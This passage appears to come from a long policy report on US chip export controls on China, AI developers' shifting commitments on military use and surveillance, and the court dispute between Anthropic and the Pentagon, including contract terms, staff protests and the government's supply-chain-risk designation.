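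For much of 2026, China's own import policy was one of the limits on its supply of H200s, so Chinese developers got far fewer chips than the looser American rule allowed. AsiaOne reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026 because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 chips each.

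Chinese developers say they are short of computing. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing, while American rivals could devote far more computing to research. A developer that is behind has a reason to blame its equipment, but these statements fit the companies' behaviour, since firms with enough chips at home would have little reason to rent so many abroad.

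### Measuring the gap between models

On 3 December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* from scores compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In October, the research group Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

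To express a gap in months, an analyst takes the lagging model's score and looks up when a leading model first reached it. If a Chinese model scores 60 in December and an American model first scored 60 in September, the gap is three months. The result depends heavily on release dates, because the gap grows every day until the Chinese developer releases a new model, when it may shrink by months. A gap in months also doesn't show how much better the leading model is, since three months can bring a large improvement or hardly any.

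Both estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which isn't quite the same as comparing China with the United States. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind in Raschka's calculation, further behind than Kimi. American companies keep their best models closed, so some of the apparent gap between the countries reflects how companies release their models. The estimates also leave out unreleased models from both countries.

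Benchmarks can also overstate the abilities of a trailing developer's models. A developer can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, which raises its scores at a fraction of the cost of the original research. The model may then do worse on tasks that no benchmark covers, and the wider gap in cybersecurity may reflect this.

For a military, the most important thing missing from the usual comparisons of US and Chinese AI is quantity. A benchmark shows how well one copy of a model works, but not how many copies a country has the chips to run. Because a shortage of chips should hurt quantity most, China could be three months behind in quality and much further behind in how much AI it can run.

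The gap between American and Chinese AI models does not measure what the controls achieved, because nobody knows how large it would have been without them. Opponents can cite a three-month gap as proof that four years of controls have failed, while supporters can reply that China, with its engineers and money, would otherwise have caught up or pulled ahead.

### Arguments over the controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the controls in 2022 on security grounds, arguing that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and logistics, to improve autonomous systems for electronic warfare and radar, and to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It did not think it could restrict only military buyers, because under China's policy of military-civil fusion an exporter often can't tell who will end up using a product. Advanced chips are also easier to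 control than other things AI needs, because they are physical objects that very few factories can make. Algorithms, by contrast, spread through papers and conversation.

This argument holds even if Chinese developers can get around the controls, as long as relying on smuggling and rental makes their computing more expensive and less reliable. The Bureau of Industry and Security was also willing to annoy industry to catch Chinese buyers by surprise. When companies complained that they had no time to prepare for the 2022 rule, the bureau replied that a six-month delay would have let those buyers stockpile equipment.

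Nvidia argues that America gains more by selling chips to China than by withholding them. Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). On this view, each chip Nvidia sells in China takes a sale from Huawei, and the income helps pay for the next generation of American chips. Chinese developers who write software for Nvidia's products also remain dependent on an American supplier, which gives Washington some influence over them. Nvidia has a financial interest in this argument, though the argument could still be right.

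Some evidence supports the related claim that controls speed up China's self-reliance. Chinese buyers who would have preferred Nvidia had to turn to companies such as Cambricon, whose products improve as more customers use them. After the 2022 rule, a member of Congress forwarded to the Bureau of Industry and Security a constituent's similar warning that foreign products would fill the gap. The bureau replied that it shared the concern about controls that other countries do not match and would keep its own as focused as it could. In September 2025 Huang warned that American curbs and Beijing's policies would together build up China's chip industry, which he described as "nanoseconds behind us".

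The events of 2025 and 2026 count against the simplest version of the claim. When Washington offered the H20 and then the H200, Beijing restricted both to favour Chinese chips. It refused 600,000 chips that Chinese companies wanted, so it had evidently decided on self-reliance for its own reasons, and American sales would not have stopped it. However, the controls may have helped it reach that decision. Washington had banned the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July, which gave Chinese officials reason to think the supply of American chips could end at any moment. Controls that go back and forth may therefore be worse than either steady controls or open sales, since they encourage China to build its own industry and still let many chips through.

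People who expect AI to transform warfare within a few years will accept a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s in exchange for a lead now, while those who expect the competition to last decades will worry more about losing the market. Tom's Hardware's *US eases Nvidia export restrictions* reports that the administration argued internally for months over how to restrict chips without hastening Chinese alternatives.

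Supporters and opponents of controls can share the complaint of one critic of the 15 percent deal, who told Fortune (2025) that "political whim" had replaced careful calculation about Chinese military power. Caixin Global reports that Washington used permission to sell the H20 as leverage in talks about tariffs and rare earths. If officials will trade a restriction for minerals, its strictness is hard to read as a measure of how dangerous they think China is.

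### What the Chinese military buys

US military demand for AI is supposed to be a response to Chinese military AI, so it matters what the Chinese military is getting. The best public evidence comes from its procurement notices, which CSET has studied for several years. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) examined 343 contracts for AI equipment from 2020 and estimated that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The purchases included autonomous vehicles, tools for analysing intelligence, and software for electronic warfare and target recognition. Many of the suppliers were private companies, and few were on American blacklists.

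In a follow-up, *Silicon Twist* (2022), CSET could identify 97 AI chips in the purchase records, nearly all designed by American companies. This supports the security case for the controls, because the Chinese military did want American chips, but it also shows that the controls are weak against small purchases. Even if all 97 had been H200s, their combined score would have been about 1.5 million, an eighth of the amount that counts as "significant" under the 2026 rule. An army that needs a few dozen chips for a radar or drone programme can get them from a distributor or a smuggler. Controls can do more to limit the training and large-scale running of frontier models, which take thousands of chips.

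*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (CSET, 2025) examines nearly 3,000 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies were prominent among the winners, but so were universities and younger private companies without an obvious military past. This roughly matches the Bureau of Industry and Security's argument that civilian and military customers were impossible to separate.

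Procurement notices have much the same limits as the Pentagon's contract records. The most sensitive purchases are secret, and a notice shows what an office wanted, which may not be what it received or used. The studies are good evidence that China is buying military AI for a wide range of uses, so American officials have grounds to see it as a rival, but they are weak evidence about frontier models because the 2020 contracts predate ChatGPT and much of what they cover is narrower software. If American officials have better information about how Chinese forces use language models, they have not published it.

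### Comparing the dates

The table sets the main changes in the chip controls beside the Pentagon's main steps in buying frontier AI.

| Date | Chip controls | Pentagon and frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Tighter: first sweeping rule | |
| October 2023 | Tighter: H800 covered | |
| Late 2024 | | Claude reaches classified networks |
| January 2025 | Tighter: diffusion rule | |
| April 2025 | Tighter: licence for H20 | |
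| May 2025 | Looser: diffusion rule not enforced | |
| June 2025 | | OpenAI agreement |
| July 2025 | Looser: H20 licences promised | Agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI |
| September 2025 | Tighter: firms owned by listed companies | |
| November 2025 | Looser: September rule suspended | |
| December 2025 | Looser: H200 sales announced | GenAI.mil opens |
| January 2026 | Looser: H200 rule | Hegseth's AI strategy |
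| February 2026 | | OpenAI on classified networks |
| May 2026 | Reminder about Chinese firms abroad | Classified agreements with a larger group |
| November 2026 | Tighter: overseas data centres | |

From May 2025 to May 2026, the Pentagon bought more frontier AI while Washington mostly loosened the controls. This is evidence against the idea that tighter controls directly increase military demand, because if they did, looser controls should have slowed the purchases.

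Comparing the dates of the controls and the purchases does little to distinguish between the theories, because the results fit nearly all of them. The dates fit the security dilemma if officials saw China becoming better equipped, and the formula for the period of advantage if the Pentagon had a fixed target. Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 fits the racing model. The dates fit diffusion theory just as well, which predicts little connection between the controls and the purchases.

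The pattern is also unsurprising, because on 312 of the 353 days from 13 May 2025 to 1 May 2026, the latest change in the controls had been a loosening. The Pentagon took five of the buying steps in the table during that period: the agreements of June and July, the opening of GenAI.mil, and the classified agreements of February and May. If it had chosen five days at random, the probability that all five followed a loosening would have been (312/353)⁵, or about 54 percent.

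The result also depends on the assumed delay between decision and signing, because agreements like those of July 2025 take time to negotiate. If the Pentagon decided three months before it signed, the July agreements followed the April restriction on the H20 and support the opposite theory. Nobody has published the dates of the decisions.

It is unclear when the controls loosened in practice. Trump announced the H200 sales in December 2025, the rule came in January, and Beijing was still holding back most of the chips in November. Deliveries should have mattered most to a Pentagon planner worried about Chinese computing power, though planners who followed the news would have reacted to the announcement. Chinese customers were also getting billions of dollars' worth of chips through data centres abroad, which a planner could not have seen from changes in the rules on direct sales.

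Language models became far more useful between 2022 and 2026, which would have increased the Pentagon's interest in them under any export policy. The administration that took office in January 2025 wanted to sell more American technology abroad and buy more of it for the armed forces. Those goals alone could produce both looser controls and larger purchases, without either causing the other.

The November 2026 rule may allow a better test of whether export controls affect the Pentagon's purchases of frontier models. Many of the earlier changes followed from the administration's trade policy, but this one was sudden and partly the result of a scandal at Nvidia. The Pentagon's needs had not changed that week. If its purchases speed up or slow down in 2027 in a way that its budget and the release of better models do not explain, the rule will be a plausible cause. If they continue as before,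 that will suggest that export controls and military purchasing have little effect on each other.

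## Developers' commitments on weapons and surveillance, 2018 to 2026

Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have each at some point prohibited weapons work or military use in their published rules. By May 2026, Google, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to let the Pentagon use their models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two.

### Google's pledges after Project Maven

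In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage in Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work, several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract, as Nolan recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026).

In June 2018, Google published AI principles that listed four kinds of technology it would not build. These included weapons or other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help to injure them, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google did not mention rival states. It said it would still work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

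Google's pledge was open to interpretation. Fortune (2018) pointed out that Google had not explained which weapons had injury as their principal purpose, or which surveillance norms it meant. A chatbot's principal purpose is not to injure anyone, so Google could probably have sold one to the Pentagon without violating the pledge as worded. Using the chatbot to choose targets would have been much harder to reconcile with the pledge.

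Google removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025. Its other two exclusions became milder promises to respect international law and human rights and to weigh benefits against risks. In Google's *Responsible AI*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, justified the revision by saying that AI had spread to billions of users and that governments and standards bodies had since written their own frameworks. They also cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead it.

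Hassabis and Manyika openly appealed to rivalry, but they named no country and didn't explain why democratic leadership in AI required Google to drop a pledge about surveillance. Senator Markey's office wrote to the company criticising the replacement language as vague. Five months later, Google was one of the four developers that agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage", according to contract papers obtained by The Intercept.

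### Changes at OpenAI and Meta in 2024

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". OpenAI then rewrote the policy, keeping a ban on using its service to develop or use weapons but deleting "military and warfare", as The Intercept reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). OpenAI described the new text as clearer and more readable, and still cites clarity in its changelog as the reason for the change.

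When pressed, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company wanted to do some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He did not mention China or any other rival. Heidy Khlaaf, then at the security firm Trail of Bits, objected that the old policy had clearly ruled out military work, while the new one emphasised flexibility and compliance with the law. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought OpenAI could now support military operations as long as the work did not involve weapons, narrowly defined. But the old ban may have been weaker than it looked, because OpenAI had declined in 2023 to say whether it would enforce it.

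That November, Meta announced that American national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama, its family of open-weight models, despite the licence's ban on military use. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, named China as a competitor and argued that the United States would benefit if American open models became the standard. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on an older version of Llama. Meta called that use unauthorised but could not stop it, so the licence restrained American contractors, who follow licence terms, more than the Chinese military.

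### Anthropic's exceptions

Anthropic announced in 2024 that selected government agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, which its general policy did not allow. The uses it listed included fighting human trafficking and warning of military action early enough for diplomats to prevent it. It did not present the change as a response to competition between states.

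Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* kept the bans on designing or using weapons, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations, even for government customers. The exception covered only models at the second of Anthropic's safety levels, which rise with a model's potential danger. When considering an exception, Anthropic looked at the agency's legal powers and how much independent oversight it had.

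By February 2026 Anthropic was defending far fewer restrictions on military use. Its terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations, and its general ban on weapons had narrowed to a ban on fully autonomous ones. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, lists military planning and cyber operations among the jobs Claude was already doing. It says that no contract with the department had ever included the two uses Amodei was refusing, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That claim is consistent with Anthropic having greatly loosened its other restrictions.

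Amodei objected to mass surveillance on principle. Government agencies can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly that frontier models are too unreliable. He wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and said that Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make the models more reliable but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

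Law enforcement agencies already felt stifled by the surveillance limit in 2025, and the Trump administration was annoyed by it, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

On 28 February 2026 OpenAI published part of its new agreement for classified work, along with three "red lines" that barred using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It justified the deal partly by citing "growing threats from potential adversaries" that were adopting AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, sceptics guessed that if Hegseth had refused Anthropic's limits, the ones he had accepted from OpenAI must be weaker or even ineffective.

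The central clause of OpenAI's agreement lets the Pentagon use the models "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law". The second phrase adds almost nothing, since every lawful use is consistent with the law. At most, it makes an illegal use also a breach of contract, which OpenAI says would allow it to terminate the agreement. The clause also refers to operational requirements and established safety protocols, but the Pentagon writes most of those.

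The strength of the weapons clause similarly depends on existing rules. The models may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Existing policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is not the same as requiring a human to decide on each attack. Bloomberg Government noted that Altman's public commitment on weapons stayed close to that policy and did not go as far as Anthropic's.

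OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change could not loosen it. That protection would matter because Trump has since ordered an update of Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons. But the published extract gives a version date, 25 January 2023, only for the directive. The sentence about human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that it means whatever policy is in force at the time.

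The surveillance terms changed more. The February text prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which arguably did not cover data that anyone can buy. After several days of criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added two sentences on 2 March that prohibit intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals" and specifically cover personal data bought from commercial sources. The law allows the government to buy such data, so the amendment limits the Pentagon more than the law does.

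The new wording still has gaps. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave out Americans whose messages the military collects while watching someone else. The term "U.S. persons" excludes most foreign visitors and temporary residents. The first new sentence begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer might read as permitting any lawful surveillance, though the explicit mention of bought data counts against that reading. OpenAI also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the models without a new agreement. The Intercept wrote that the company's muddled statements that week had raised further questions about how far it would go to accommodate the government.

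### Control of the safety systems

OpenAI's better argument is that it has technical control over how its models are used. It runs them only in the cloud, and it says it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards and can update the programs that detect forbidden uses. It says other developers weakened their safeguards for national security customers and relied on usage policies instead. If OpenAI's control is real, a modest promise from the Pentagon could be more effective than Anthropic's stricter terms, because Anthropic cannot monitor compliance with them.

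A developer that controls the safeguards can therefore limit use in ways that the words "all lawful purposes" do not. But the published extract doesn't show whose decision would stand if OpenAI blocked a request that the Pentagon considered lawful. An update to a safety filter might also count as a material change that needs the government's approval under Trump's June directive. The disputed contract wording on "minimal refusal rates" suggests that the Pentagon would press for less blocking.

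OpenAI also argues that a cloud model can't power a fully autonomous weapon, because such a weapon would have to carry the model on board. A cloud model can't control a drone that flies beyond radio contact, but it could still pick targets from a data centre and send them to drones over a working link. OpenAI relies on its filters and staff, as well as the contract, to prevent that.

In July OpenAI published principles for all its national security work, and they are looser on weapons than the February red line. The company will not support systems that attack without "appropriate levels of human authorization", but it does not require "a human decision on every discrete system action". People must set the type of target, the area, the duration and other constraints in advance. A drone that chose and attacked tanks by itself within those constraints could be allowed. OpenAI gives uses related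 to targeting "heightened scrutiny" but does not forbid them.

OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) describes the February restrictions as consistent with these principles and applies the principles to the Pentagon contract. The restrictions and principles are consistent only if "direct autonomous weapons" has a narrow meaning. OpenAI argues that elected governments should make most of these decisions, and it supports legislation on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It also warns that the balance of power could shift against democracies if authoritarian states had advanced AI and the United States and its allies did not.

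### Google's and xAI's terms for classified use

Google sought limits like Anthropic's. In mid-April 2026, during negotiations with the Pentagon, it was pushing for a ban on domestic mass surveillance and on fully autonomous weapons without human oversight, according to OECD's *Google Negotiates Pentagon Deal for Gemini AI with Safeguards* (2026). About two weeks later, it signed a deal allowing use for "any lawful government purpose". In the wording quoted by The Next Web, the system is not meant for, and "should not be used for", mass surveillance at home or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control.

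The sentence uses "should not", which expresses a wish, instead of "shall not", which would have created a duty. Experts told Nolan that it imposes no enforceable obligation. The sentence is also ambiguous, because the phrase about human oversight can apply to surveillance as well as weapons. Read that way, the sentence does not even discourage mass surveillance that a human supervises.

Google also gave up the technical control that OpenAI says it kept. It agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Nolan that this obliges Google to remove safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available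 evidence. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract and that other clauses might undermine its assurances.

xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems in February, before OpenAI or Google did, as Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported. The company has explained itself very little. According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), it did not respond to repeated requests for comment, so there is no stated reason to compare with those of its competitors.

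### Current policies and positions on chips

| Company | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance | Who enforces the limits | Chip exports to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No fully autonomous weapons with today's models | No mass domestic surveillance; lawful foreign intelligence allowed | Anthropic, by contract alone on closed networks | Favours strong controls |
| OpenAI | Humans must set the bounds, but need not decide on each attack | No mass domestic surveillance; no deliberate monitoring of US persons under the Pentagon contract | OpenAI, through cloud safeguards, staff and the right to terminate | Not covered in its national security principles |
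| Google | "Should not" be used without appropriate oversight | Same wording as for weapons | The Pentagon; Google adjusts filters on request | Unclear; wants fewer foreign barriers to American AI |
| Meta (2024 terms for Llama) | General military ban, with an exception for US national security users | Unclear for those users | Mostly the user, who runs the model | Unclear |
| xAI | Any lawful use | Any lawful use | Unclear | Unclear |

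For everyone except approved customers, OpenAI's public policy is stricter than the table suggests. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid using its services for weapons or for national security work without the company's approval, which it grants case by case. A reader of the policy would see a ban on weapons but could not tell what the Pentagon may do.

Anthropic has the clearest position on chips. In its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, Google describes a "global AI competition" and asks the government to fight foreign rules that hinder American exports, but it could mean cloud services in Europe as easily as chips in China.

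### Supporting chip controls while refusing some uses

Amodei wants strong chip controls "to ensure a democratic advantage" and wants American forces to use AI against "autocratic adversaries". Fortune (2026) reports that he told CBS News he meant countries such as China and Russia. A critic might reply that someone who believes this should not withhold a capability from the American military. The critic could argue that Anthropic's refusal would not stop China's army from building autonomous weapons, and that if the danger is as great as Amodei thinks, elected leaders should decide which risks to take in meeting it.

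The surveillance limit is fairly easy to defend against this objection. Amodei wants to win the competition so that democracies survive, and a government that watches its whole population would damage the democracy he wants to protect. The limit also does little to weaken the United States against China, since spying on Americans in bulk would not help the military fight at sea. Some counterintelligence work inside the United States might suffer, but Amodei says he supports lawful counterintelligence.

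The limit on autonomous weapons is harder to defend on these grounds, because such weapons could matter a great deal in a war with China. Amodei's position is consistent only while the models are unreliable, as he more or less says himself. A weapon that hits the wrong target or its own side doesn't help a country compete. But armies often field imperfect weapons when the alternative is worse, and the Pentagon could reasonably want to judge for itself when a model is good enough. Anthropic says that it has never sought a role in operational decisions and that its exceptions concern broad areas of use. That distinction is reasonable if both sides know the rule in advance, though it would be little help to a commander who needed the excluded capability.

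Chip controls can also make restraint easier. In the racing model, a team with a longer lead can take more safety precautions without falling behind, so a developer who wants limits on weapons has good reason to want China's access to chips restricted. Amodei does not make this argument in his statement, but it reconciles his two positions better than patriotism does. Its weakness is that officials may use the lead to move faster, as Hegseth's strategy suggests they will, and warnings about China make it easier for them to do so.

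Anthropic also has a commercial interest in chip controls, because they hold back Chinese competitors. But Amodei says the company gave up "several hundred million dollars" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which is more than the $200 million ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. Self-interest alone doesn't explain well why Anthropic both supported the controls and cut off those firms.

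### Staff protests in 2026

More than 580 Google employees signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work. Google confirmed the deal the next day and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter eventually drew around a thousand signatures, and that many colleagues had never heard of the deal because management had not announced it internally.

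Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, spent two months trying to stop the deal and later left. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he writes that senior managers had insisted Google would not give in, and that Hassabis maintained afterwards that the AI principles "haven't changed". Turner argues that a company can help Western democracies compete with China without accepting every demand Trump makes.

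Other departures followed. A Google director who resigned in June accused management of losing its moral compass (Collins, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*, 2026). In October the research engineer Sofia Liguori left DeepMind over its current military contracts (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026). *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the BBC found other staff who had left or were preparing to leave.

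None of this has visibly changed Google's contract. A former employee who resigned over Project Maven told Nolan that staff have less influence than in 2018 because layoffs have made them easier to replace and Google has closed many of the internal mailing lists they used to organise. But Google dropped out of the Pentagon's $100 million drone-swarm contest after an ethics review, The Next Web reports, so its internal checks may still stop work that is plainly about weapons.

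British staff are now trying to unionise. On 12 November two unions asked the UK's Central Arbitration Committee to order a ballot that could give union membership to about 1,000 DeepMind employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google DeepMind says it has acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides. Google would find a recognised union harder to ignore than a letter, but the union would still have to persuade it to change a contract with a foreign government.

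Protest achieved more at OpenAI, which amended its Pentagon agreement on 2 March, within days of making it. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics at OpenAI, resigned because the company had announced the deal before properly defining the limits on surveillance and lethal autonomy. Some customers boycotted ChatGPT, and Altman apologised for the deal, admitting it had looked "sloppy and opportunistic". OpenAI also held listening sessions with staff before publishing its July principles. Staff, customers and journalists were all complaining at once, so nobody can say how much the employees contributed to the amendment.

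### Rivalry, revenue and political pressure

OpenAI and Anthropic did not mention rivalry when they made their first exceptions in 2024, although developers might have been expected to do so if it had driven them to loosen their limits. Meta named China that November, Google cited global competition in February 2025, and OpenAI has referred to adversaries or authoritarian states in each of its main statements on military work in 2026. Rivalry may have become more important to the companies over those two years, or just more acceptable to mention.

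Rivalry with China also doesn't explain well why the companies acted differently, since all of them face it. xAI accepted any lawful use, Google settled for "should not" wording, OpenAI negotiated some real limits, and Anthropic refused the any-lawful-use clause. Anthropic gave up the least, though it talks about autocratic adversaries at least as much as the others do. Four companies are a small sample, but if belief in the rivalry made developers abandon their limits, one would expect nearly the opposite pattern.

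Revenue is a plausible reason for OpenAI's change in 2024. OpenAI wanted to work with DARPA, and its main investor, Microsoft, was already a large defence contractor. Revenue explains less about 2026, because a $200 million contract ceiling is tiny beside Google's annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars, and the Pentagon had initially committed only about $2 million to OpenAI. The companies may, however, be thinking of much larger contracts later.

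Political pressure is the explanation that best fits the events of 2026. The Pentagon demanded the same clause from every developer and punished Anthropic, the one that refused. A federal appeals court upheld that punishment in September (C4ISRNet, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Google was asking for firm bans in April but signed without them, two months after it saw Anthropic punished. Nolan notes that Google can now argue that refusing the clause would have exposed it to serious legal and business risks. The evidence of political pressure is weaker for Google's earlier change. Fortune (2025) observed that the change came weeks after Pichai attended Trump's inauguration, but nobody has published a White House demand that Google drop its pledges.

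Rivalry may still have mattered a great deal indirectly, because Hegseth used the AI race to justify the clause he then imposed on developers. If so, competition with China weakened the companies' limits mainly by changing what their largest government customer was willing to threaten. This explanation assumes that Hegseth meant what he wrote, and an administration that disliked corporate restrictions for other reasons could have made the same threats.

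## Court records of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The court records from Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Pentagon reveal much of a private negotiation. They include extracts from emails, sworn statements from both sides and the memo that justified calling the company a supply chain risk. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. But on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the exclusion of Claude under a different law.

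### The negotiation

The dispute grew out of talks in autumn 2025 about expanding the Pentagon's use of Claude by putting it on GenAI.mil. During those talks, the department asked for an all-lawful-uses clause that would also cover its contractors and subcontractors. Until then it had treated Anthropic as a safe supplier. It had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, with the usage restrictions already in force, and the district court found no sign that the department saw a supply chain risk before 2 March 2026.

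Amodei and the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, exchanged polite emails from 4 December to 4 March and traded drafts of the contract. On 15 January Amodei explained Anthropic's proposed limits in detail and wrote that they came from the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from any wish to second-guess the military. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its principle of allowing all lawful uses.

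The two sides were also arguing in public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments, and on 12 February he gave the New York Times an interview on the subject. Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". People familiar with the talks briefed reporters, and both negotiators complained about the "noise". The publicity later mattered because Anthropic claimed the government had punished it for speaking.

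### The ultimatum of 24 February

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, gave an account of the meeting that the government did not dispute. She reported that Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. He said that if it refused, he would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency.

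He also said the department might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the limits. The 1950 law lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

Lin thought that this threat undermined the other one, because it would be odd to ban a company the country cannot do without. The threats are easier to reconcile if Hegseth's real worry was depending on a supplier that could say no, since that worry grows with the value of the product. Either way, the threat is good evidence of demand, because a buyer has little reason to threaten to commandeer a product it could easily replace. Hegseth may have been bluffing, though, and in the end he excluded Claude instead.

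Amodei refused on 26 February, writing in a public statement that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted.

### The directives and the designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that relied on it, such as the Pentagon. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that his department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for their non-military work.

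The formal reasons came after the announcements on Friday. The following Monday, Michael completed a four-page memo describing the risk, and on Tuesday, 3 March, Hegseth signed the designation. On Wednesday morning Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the designation letter the same day. On Thursday the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

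Hegseth used two laws. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets him exclude a supplier from the Pentagon's national security systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, can apply more widely across the government. Lawfare, a website on national security law, found only one publicly reported earlier use of such powers, in September 2025.

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March, because challenges under the 2018 act go straight to the D.C. Circuit. It had not yet seen the government's full reasoning. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court in its brief that it did not receive one document, a "Determination" dated 3 March, until 19 March.

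### What the limits meant in practice

Anthropic's two limits were promises in a contract, and the company cannot access a model once the military has it. According to evidence in court, it also cannot send an update as it would for ordinary software, and has to train a new model to replace the old one. The department and its cloud providers then test the new model with prompts that imitate real tasks and decide whether to install it. Anthropic answers their questions but does not run or supervise the tests.

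Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and on 17 March he swore that the company's leaders were reasonably likely to do so. A week later he filed a second declaration that discussed only the risk from new versions. Government lawyers eventually told Lin that access to a model already in use was not the department's "true concern". They argued instead that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral and policy judgments into a future model.

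The two limits therefore depended on the military and its contractors keeping their word. They may well have kept it, since the contractors that hosted Claude had agreed to the usage policy, and a company that knowingly breaks a supplier's terms risks being sued and losing the product. The Pentagon was also determined to remove the wording, which suggests that it expected to follow whatever it signed.

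### The government's case

According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon on 4 December that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the red lines. If missiles were approaching a warship and the contract forbade the only defence fast enough to stop them, an officer would have to telephone the company and hope that someone there agreed, and no commander can plan on that basis. Anthropic apparently offered the call as a concession, because otherwise there would have been no exceptions at all, but it is the government's most persuasive example of what dependence on a supplier could mean.

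In his memo, Michael turned the offer into a claim that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that the company had sought control over operations beyond the usage policy.

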